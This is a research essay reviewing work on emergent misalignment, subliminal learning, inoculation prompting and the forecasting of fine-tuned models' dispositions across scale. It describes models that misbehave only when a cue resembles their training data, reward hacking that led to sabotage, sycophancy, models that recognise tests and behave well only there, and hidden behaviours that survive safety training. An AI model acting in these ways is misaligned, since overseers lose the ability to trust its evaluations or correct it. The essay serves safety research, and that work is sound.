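Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning comes from fine-tuning with LoRA and disappears when all the weights can change. But Tang and colleagues produced it while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

A favorite animal is much simpler than a goal, but more complex traits can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent after training on unrelated data from a teacher with that skill. No system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) produced the same improvement. A developer who trains one model on another's outputs therefore can't rule out an unwanted trait by reading the data. Repeated copying doesn't seem to amplify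 traits much, at least for simple preferences. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows seven traits through successive generations of models and reports that they mostly weakened or held steady.

### Changing the context of the same data

When users requested insecure code for a class, their stated reason may have limited how far the bad behavior generalized. If so, developers could limit generalization from other examples of bad behavior by adding a reason to the training data, which Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting.

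One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" and the prompt was removed for testing, the model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. Another experiment used insecure code as the training data. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention any errors in the code had no such benefit, so the meaning of the prompt matters.

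Tan and colleagues argue that the prompt makes the unwanted behavior less surprising. Gradient descent makes large changes when the model gives the training answers low probability. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere. To test this, they first taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. After that, the prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as the direct instruction. But a matching experiment with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked much less well.

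MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation substantially reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking, and Anthropic has used it to train its production models. However, Dubiński and colleagues showed that this and other remedies can leave misalignment that appears only when a question resembles the training data.

| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
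|---|---|---|
| Insecure code requested for a class (GPT-4.1) | Near 0 | 7.1 percent (the question mentions a class) |
| 20 percent insecure code, 80 percent ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4 percent | 22.3 percent (the answer must be a Python string) |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats (GPT-4o) | Near 0 | 0.41 percent (the answer must be a Python string) |
| 20 percent poisonous fish recipes, 80 percent safe recipes (GPT-4o) | 0 | 8.7 percent (for a question about boredom on a fishing trip) |

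The class control looked harmless in the original experiment, but the first row qualifies that finding. The problem doesn't affect every model equally, since GPT-4o trained on the same control data reached only 0.3 percent with the class cue.

Inoculation can make a behavior more common in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the Hitler persona in nine of ten runs when there was no system prompt. When they restored the training prompt, the models identified as Hitler nearly 100 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona in many cases. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only wording very similar to that prompt brought the persona back.

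Such a model has learned to behave differently in contexts that resemble part of its training data. It resembles a deceptively aligned model because it passes ordinary tests and misbehaves elsewhere, but it can do this without any plan to deceive.

Evidence that misalignment is easy to reverse also needs careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues almost completely suppressed misalignment in GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly rapid recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, which they had misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. The model then seemed to resist becoming misaligned again. They later noticed that the good answers they trained it on were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

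### Why narrow training has broad effects

OpenAI's explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other traits. Wang and colleagues looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, selected the 1,000 of 2.1 million features that had strengthened most, and then increased or decreased each one.

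A "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, was the most influential. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports similar results in four open models, where strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent.

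This is good evidence that such features help cause the behavior, but it doesn't explain why training strengthens them instead of teaching the model only to write bad code. The persona account may also rule out very little, because we could probably think of a character who fits almost any new result.

Another explanation is inductive bias. Suppose a model is trained on bad medical advice. It could learn "give bad advice when the question is about medicine" or simply "give bad advice". Both rules fit the data, but training may find the second more easily because it has no condition. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that general misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset and found no strong run that fit the data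 equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Narrower learning is possible, though. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) reduced the spread of unsafe advice by training only a model's last three layers.

This explanation is compatible with OpenAI's. The general rule may be easy to learn because the model already has the character and only needs to strengthen it.

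Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account and emphasize similarity to the training data instead. They found more misalignment on questions that the original model represented as closer to the fine-tuning examples. The format of the data mattered as well as the subject. Datasets written as code produced about half as much misalignment on average as datasets with the same content written as advice. This fits their account, since the test questions ask for opinions and advice, and it may partly explain why insecure code has a weaker effect than bad advice.

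Similarity helps explain where misalignment appears, including the results with fish recipes and Python strings. It does less to explain why the answers are malicious. A model trained on insecure code could have answered a similar question carelessly instead of praising Nazis.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) first trained a model to respond the same way under a special prompt, such as one describing a playful mentor, as under its default prompt. It then trained the model to reward hack under the special prompt. Without the first step, the hacking stayed partly confined to the mentor persona, with a gap of 18.5 percentage points between the two prompts. The first step eliminated this gap. A behavior may therefore spread further when the persona that learns it is closer to the model's usual one.

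## Whether the fine-tuning results could have been predicted

Researchers proposed the persona account and its rivals after they had seen emergent misalignment, so it isn't impressive that each one fits the known results. It would be more impressive if someone had predicted them. Predictions come in three grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Fit.** Researchers find a quantity that tracks results they already have.
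2. **Held-out prediction.** They settle on a method using some of the results, then apply it to models, datasets or questions they had set aside. The method may use only the original model and the training data.
3. **Registered forecast.** They publish a forecast before anyone has run the experiment.

A researcher fitting known results can try many quantities and report the one that fits best. Predicting held-out cases removes most of that freedom, although researchers still choose the cases and may know roughly how they turned out. Registering a forecast before the results exist removes the remaining freedom.

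### A blind survey

Before publishing the insecure-code experiment, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers how surprising they would find each result on a long list that mixed the real results with plausible alternatives. Boing Boing's *emergent misalignment ai trained to write insecure code* (2025) quotes Owain Evans, a member of the team, as saying that those surveyed found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

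The survey is a useful check on hindsight. After publication, some people said online that the result was obvious, since a model trained to harm users in one area should be expected to harm them in others. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans's reply that researchers who didn't know the results had not expected them. Hiding the real results in a list was also sensible, because anyone asked about a single strange outcome would suspect it had happened.

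But a rating of surprise isn't a probability, so we can't score these answers as forecasts. Evans called it a "little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, and said he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that predicted this kind of generalization. The survey may also make researchers look worse at prediction than they are, because experiments become famous partly for being surprising. A fair test would include many fine-tuning runs in which nothing unusual happened.

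### Language models as forecasters

Language models can make far more forecasts than a panel of researchers. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had models propose 288 changes to machine learning programs, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. They ran the changes and asked five models to predict each new score from the code and the proposed change.

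The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 percent of the time. Its R² was 0.49, which means the real outcomes accounted for about half the variation in its predictions. All five models underestimated large changes. Performance also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another, so a good record on some tasks is little reason to trust a forecast on a new one.

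Past results may help predict the results of fine-tuning. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on over 2,600 records of experiments and found that giving a model relevant research knowledge could improve its ranking of proposed experiments more than switching to a different model.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) comes closest to a registered forecast. It used 12 pilot runs to set its rules of analysis before any test run had finished. One tested change froze part of the network from step 150 onward. In the pilot, this raised the loss by only 0.002 at the cutoff for forecasts, but by 0.097 at the end of training. Extrapolating from the early loss would therefore miss the damage, though a forecaster who understood the code might foresee it.

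These experiments mostly concern how well a model performs. The same design would work for a disposition such as deceptiveness, with the rate of deceptive answers in place of the loss, but dispositions seem harder to forecast.

### Projecting data onto trait directions

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one way to predict a model's disposition from its fine-tuning data. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as being evil. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor tracks similar directions during fine-tuning.

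To forecast the effect of a dataset, researchers run each training answer y through the original model, along with the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt x. If a(x, y) is the model's internal activity on a prompt and answer, the predictor is the average of

(a(x, y) − a(x, y′)) · v

over the dataset. A large positive value means that the training answers are more "evil" than the model's own, so training on them should push the model in that direction. A developer can calculate this without training anything.

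These directions form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors for four traits from checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and found that vectors from early in pre-training could still steer the finished assistant. That makes it more plausible that fine-tuning acts on traits already in the model. But even if a vector can steer the model, fine-tuning on a given dataset may not move the model in that direction.

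The developer also has to choose the traits in advance, and harmful data may not look harmful. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) considers data with hidden signals, as in subliminal learning, and argues that neither human annotators nor leading language models can effectively identify them. Its method averages the original model's internal representations of the dataset, adds that average to the model's activity while it answers questions, and checks the answers for unwanted behavior. This avoids interpreting the data but requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

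### What a correlation of −0.73 means

Li and colleagues dispute the persona account and instead use a prompt's similarity to the training prompts to predict how a fine-tuned model will respond to it. They fine-tuned models on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, they measured the distance between its representation in the original model and the average representation of the training prompts. A language model scored how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

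The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. A value of −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance rose, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern came from fine-tuning. The regularity is real, and finding it required nothing from the fine-tuned model except the scores being predicted.

The correlation of −0.73 may overstate how well distance predicts evilness for individual prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and correlated the bin averages, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If evilness fell linearly with distance and everything else were random noise, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts would be enough to produce −0.73 across bins of 20. Distance would then explain only about 5 percent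 of the variation between prompts. Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation in each model, which they could identify only after seeing the results, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

More importantly, the correlation describes differences between prompts within a model that is already misaligned, so it can't be used to predict whether the misalignment will occur. If one model's scores ran from 0 to 2 and another's from 20 to 80, both could have a correlation of −0.73. The main result also measures distance from the training prompts without their answers. A dataset that paired the same medical questions with good advice would give the same distances, but we wouldn't expect it to make the model evil.

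Distance also fails to predict the scores when the meaning of a prompt stays fixed. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the standard eight questions, which changed the evilness scores by 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. These changes had almost no correlation with distance. They got better predictions, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, by fitting a new direction to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts. But that requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, so developers can't use it as a warning before training.

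Zhang and colleagues had similar success in predicting which questions would produce harmful answers. They used a model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterward. Their predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation on questions left out of the fitting. However, the method needs a fine-tuned model's scores on some questions before it can predict the others, and they tested it only on Qwen models fine-tuned with LoRA.

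### Does similarity refute the persona account?

Li and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil persona, it should behave like a model instructed to be evil. On a broader set of 2,000 prompts, four models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and evilness. The original models, when instructed to be evil, averaged −0.08.

The instructed models behind that average varied widely, from +0.69 for Gemma to −0.66 for Olmo, and Olmo's value was almost the same as after fine-tuning. The evidence counts against a complete switch to an evil character, but less strongly against a milder persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that appears mainly when a question resembles the training data. The conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found looks much like this.

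Their stronger evidence comes from comparing the direction in which internal activity shifts when models trained on different datasets become misaligned. In Olmo, bad medical advice and bad financial advice gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Bad medical advice and insecure code gave unrelated directions, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction from it raised the rate to 15.3 percent. A forecaster who assumed a single "misalignment direction" for every dataset could therefore predict a decrease in misalignment where there was an increase.

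### Forecasting for new models and new data

The most demanding test so far holds out both models and datasets. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on selections from 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. The task was to predict whether training a given model on a given dataset would increase one kind of failure significantly, and by more than that model's usual drift when trained on harmless data. They reserved five of the strongest models and nine datasets for the test, and fitted their method only on the rest.

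Language models did badly when asked for a probability directly, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. (AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.) The target model did no better at forecasting its own behavior, scoring 0.448. Some of these forecasters came out long after emergent misalignment was discovered, and their training data presumably covered it, which makes their poor performance more striking.

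The method that worked best combines four signals in a simple formula:

- how often this kind of failure increased in earlier training runs
- a language model's rating of how consistently the data encourage this failure
- the highest such rating across all 16 failures
- how often the original model already gives the misaligned answer

The formula relies mainly on the highest rating, so a dataset that strongly encourages any one failure is a warning about the others too. The table compares the formula with other forecasters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure increased, 0 if not), so lower is better. The first two rows follow from the proportion of test cases in which the failure increased (95 of 426).

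| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "No" every time | 0.5 | 0.223 |
| "22 percent" every time | 0.5 | 0.173 |
| Inkling, an open model, without special training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Formula combining the four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula when given the same signals, but its probabilities were less accurate than a constant prediction of 22 percent.

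Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because always predicting "no" is right in 78 percent of cases. It would be right in 83 percent if only 2 of 12 models showed an effect. The formula was right in 69.7 percent of cases on a version of the test with equal numbers of increases and non-increases. If it is equally accurate on increases and non-increases, it would correctly identify about 66 of the 95 increases in the original test and predict about 100 increases that did not occur. Its overall accuracy would then be lower than that of always predicting "no", which would identify none of the 95 increases.

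This is evidence that held-out prediction can transfer to new data and stronger models, but I think the uncertainty is larger than the reported range of 0.774 to 0.827.

The range treats all 426 cases as independent, but they come from only 27 fine-tuned models, each tested for about 16 failures. Some of the held-out flawed datasets also came from the same generation process as those used for fitting.

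Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match what it does in conversation. When they used their signals to remove suspicious examples from ordinary chat data, the retrained models usually did better on the multiple-choice test. In an automated audit of longer conversations, the benefit was too small to distinguish from noise. Their method also depends on a language model detecting what is wrong with the data, so it would probably miss a preference for owls hidden in lists of numbers.

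### What should a forecast predict?

Even a perfect forecast of the usual misalignment rate would miss differences in specific behaviors. Domingues and colleagues, who created the EMERGE benchmark, compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the standard eight questions. They measured each behavior's increase as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20 to 60 percent counts as 0.5. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight behaviors, most often deception.

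The headline rate still tracks the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But a developer choosing safeguards also needs to know what kind of change to expect, such as whether a model will lie to users or insult them.

Forecasters also need to know which models are susceptible. Averaged over 13 datasets and all the behaviors, the increase was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, though part of Ministral's increase may reflect a loss of general ability. None of the predictors described here offers an obvious way to foresee differences this large. Chen and colleagues used only one signal about the individual model, its rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning. That signal alone had an AUROC of 0.410, which is worse than guessing.

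### A test that would settle the question

Nobody can now make a blind forecast of the original insecure-code result, because every serious forecaster knows about it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call for a science that can predict when and why training will cause misalignment. To find out whether one exists, researchers would have to register forecasts for experiments that nobody has run:

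1. The organizers collect many proposed fine-tuning experiments and choose some at random, so that the test includes dull ones as well as those that someone expects to be surprising.
2. Researchers, language models and formulas all receive the original models and the training data. For each experiment, they submit a probability that each behavior will increase by more than a stated amount, and an estimate of the size of the increase.
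3. The organizers publish the forecasts, then train each model with several random seeds and test it in open-ended conversations.
4. They compare the forecasts with simple base rates, and treat all the results from one training run as a single cluster when calculating the uncertainty.

Each experiment would need a matched control, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's alignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* handles this by measuring the difference between models trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code.

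Answers written by people would be a good source of hard cases, since existing results on them differ. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that human-written data made models broadly misaligned only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site and found broad misalignment even with the highest-voted answers, though more with the most downvoted ones. A useful theory should predict which result a new model and a new set of human answers will produce.

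The test would be feasible for supervised fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues trained 104 models on harmful data for their benchmark, and Chen and colleagues' datasets had only 1,000 examples each.

Reinforcement learning would be much harder to include. Li et al., Zhang et al. and Chen et al. tested their predictors only on supervised fine-tuning, where a forecaster can read the training answers in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces those answers during training, so a forecaster would have only the tasks, the grading method and the original model. To predict the sabotage that MacDiarmid et al. observed, a forecaster would first have to predict that the model would learn to cheat, and then what else it would learn from cheating.

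## Extrapolating dispositions across model scale

Developers train few models at the largest size, so to forecast how such a model will behave, they have to start from smaller ones. For the loss, scaling laws make this work well. The most widely used one, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) adopt in *Small-Scale Experiments*, has the form

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and researchers fit the other constants to small training runs. Compute, C, is proportional to N × D. If a developer divides it between size and data in the best way, the reducible loss, L − E, follows a power law:

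L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

If a and b are both 0.1, the exponent is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Another tenfold increase in compute cuts 11 percent of what remains, so halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute.

Even these laws can be hard to fit reliably. Lourie and colleagues fitted one to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on a model with 268 million. They couldn't fit a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 hyperparameter combinations at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

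### Smooth averages and abrupt behaviors

The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions. Some skills improve early and others late, so the average can fall smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly. A single behavior hardly affects the average. If one token in a million bears on whether a model deceives its user, raising the loss on those tokens by 1.0 would raise the overall loss by only 0.000001. We could therefore forecast the loss almost perfectly and still be unable to predict whether the model will deceive its user.

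Task performance lies between loss and dispositions, and researchers have put much more effort into forecasting it than dispositions. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that researchers can't predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps in performance come from the choice of metric. They found mostly smooth curves when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, but accepted that some real discontinuities might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

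Suppose an answer is correct only if 20 tokens in a row are correct, and the chance of getting each one right rises from 0.8 to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 as models grow. The chance of a correct answer then rises from 1 percent to 12, 36 and 82 percent. Someone who tracks the probability of each token could predict this improvement from small models whose final scores make the task look hopeless.

The same method might work for a disposition. One could track the probability that each model gives to a deceptive answer instead of counting deceptive answers, since the count may be zero in every small model. However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that the jumps disappear and calls one of Schaeffer's criteria for emergence notably stringent.

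### How often task forecasts fail

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 public models to avoid the expense of training their own. Among 77 base models, one underlying dimension accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and three accounted for about 97 percent. Within a model family, the first dimension rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these dimensions to performance on harder tasks.

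"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 already existed, so this was a held-out prediction, but the paper also registered its fitted curves for testing on future models.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39 percent). On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in method also affected the trends. One test of common sense had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another that used a different number of answer choices.

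A partial remedy from Lourie, Cho and colleagues relies on evidence that models with equal pre-training loss have equal capabilities, whatever their size or architecture, if they are pre-trained on the same data. I don't expect this to hold for dispositions. The 100 BERT models, for example, matched on ordinary sentences but differed on sentences designed to expose shortcuts.

### A fitted curve for overoptimization

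Work on reward models has produced the closest thing to a scaling law for a disposition. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. The quality of the answers rises at first, then falls as the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgments, optimized answers against a proxy, and recorded the score from the large "gold" model. One method was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. The other was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, the gold score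 R follows

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, so they predicted the later results in advance, which is rare in this field. The coefficients also changed smoothly with proxy size, which let the researchers predict the best achievable gold score for proxies of different sizes.

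The researchers expected a larger language model to exploit the proxy faster, but models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters exploited it almost equally. They also failed to find a good formula for the proxy's own scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that have no separate reward model.

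This worked because Gao and colleagues had a single continuous score for what they cared about and used the same procedure at every size. The curve is useful for deciding when to stop optimizing. But it shows only how much quality is lost, so a developer couldn't use it to predict whether the model will flatter users, pad its answers or do something worse.

### Sycophancy and coherence

Early work on other dispositions mostly reported whether they rose or fell with size. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. Other researchers collected examples of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, but performance on some tasks was U-shaped, falling and then rising with size, so extrapolating the early trend would have given the wrong direction.

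Newer results on sycophancy also show no consistent trend with scale. Domingues and colleagues measured how much harmful fine-tuning increased sycophancy, as a share of the largest possible increase. The figure rose from 0.005 in the Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters to 0.116 in the one with 12 billion, but fell from 0.223 in the Qwen3 model with 8 billion to 0.173 in the one with 32 billion.

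For inner alignment, it matters more whether larger models act on more consistent goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. The chance of a circular preference, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1 percent in the largest models. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes this finding. Its test uses 146 statements, each with three better and three worse versions. A model is inconsistent if it prefers A to B and an improved A to A, but prefers B to the improved A. On this test, models were less coherent than the earlier work suggested, and reasoning seemed to matter more than size.

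Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They asked a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which comes from making the same mistake consistently, and variance, which comes from making different ones. "Incoherence" here means variance's share of the error. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Incoherence can rise even when variance falls, if bias² falls proportionally more. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 percent.

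Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. I think this goes further than their evidence. Most of their tests had known right answers and were unlikely to reveal a goal that differs from the intended one only in new situations. A CoinRun agent that always runs past the coin makes an error that is almost all bias, but nobody would have seen this error on the training levels.

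### Emergent misalignment in larger models

The broadest test of whether model size affects emergent misalignment is *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, by Schreiber and Goldstein. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and GPT-4o on insecure code. For comparison, they trained the same models on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. For some of the open models, the table gives the secure-code version's average score minus the insecure-code version's, so a higher number means more emergent misalignment. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

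| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds. Three more did so with one seed. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between size and the average difference was 0.67, so size accounts for about 45 percent of the variation.

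Studying only small models can mislead us about larger ones. In models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, the average difference ranged from −0.97 to 0.67. Extending that trend to 671 billion parameters would have given us little reason to expect DeepSeek-V3.1's average of 3.74.

But the correlation is a weak basis for a law. It comes from 13 models and depends mostly on the few with more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. The two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters, yet the chat version's average difference is about twice the base version's, so post-training seems to matter a lot. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could have missed an effect that begins above 200 billion.

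Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and looked for the last one without a significant difference. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that had become misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the skill at writing insecure code. In the other two, it would have kept 75 and 87 percent. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so they cut its learning rate to 3 percent of the default, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98 percent of the skill.

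These results support their view that the misalignment comes from training for too long, at least with code. With bad medical advice, however, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 percent of the task, and early stopping never prevented this without sacrificing more than a tenth of the skill. Early stopping worked better at preventing a loss of truthfulness on a separate test. The correlation with model size was also higher for medical advice, at 0.90. A checkpoint without a significant difference isn't necessarily safe, since the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

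If overtraining is the cause, the correlation with size may partly reflect how quickly models learn. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the task by step 8 of 40, so it trained for 32 more steps on a task it had mostly learned. Llama-3.1-70B had learned 87 percent by step 28. Comparing models after equal progress on the task, instead of after equal numbers of steps, would help separate the effect of overtraining from that of size.

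### What else changes with size

When AI developers train a larger model, they usually also change the pre-training data, the fine-tuning examples and the rewards. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible to emergent misalignment, even though both were larger than several models that were much more susceptible. A forecaster who attributed this to size could be badly wrong about the next model. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models of different sizes with the same data and post-training, using several seeds for each size.

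Extrapolating dispositions across model scale would also require agreement on what to measure. Loss has a standard definition, and Gao and colleagues had their gold score, but there is no agreed unit of deceptiveness or misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication with GPT-4o, the gap between the secure-code and insecure-code models was 6.5 points on one set of 48 questions, 11.7 on the original eight questions and 23.1 on a test of deception. The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned.

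A measure applied consistently can still come to mean something different as models improve. Suppose a small model gives deceptive answers 4 percent of the time, both in tests and in use. A larger model is equally deceptive in use, but it recognizes half the tests and behaves well in those. Its measured rate would be 2 percent, and a curve through the two points would suggest that deception declines with scale.

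## Average-case prediction and worst-case assurance

If a model recognized every test and behaved honestly during it, its measured rate of deception would be zero. Deceptive alignment is this extreme case, in which a system acts on its own goal only when doing so is safe for it. The methods researchers have tested so far mostly offer average-case prediction, a forecast of typical behavior over a range of inputs or training runs. Ruling out a hidden goal requires worst-case assurance, or grounds for believing that no situation, however rare, triggers unacceptable behavior.

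### What a passed test tells us

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a passed test on the odds that a model is deceptive:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | deceptive) / P(pass | aligned)

Suppose we start with a 10 percent chance that the model is deceptive. If deceptive and aligned models are both 99 percent likely to pass each test, that chance stays at 10 percent however many tests the model passes.

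Tests are more useful if deceptive models sometimes fail them. If deceptive models pass 90 percent of the time and aligned models 99 percent, ten passes in a row lower the chance of deception from 10 percent to about 4 percent, and 100 passes lower it to less than 1 in 100,000. But this calculation assumes the tests are independent. A system that reliably recognizes tests will pass the hundredth for the same reason it passed the first, so the later passes add almost no evidence. Developers have found that recent models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated. Researchers have also trained models to have hidden behaviors, some of which survived standard safety training.

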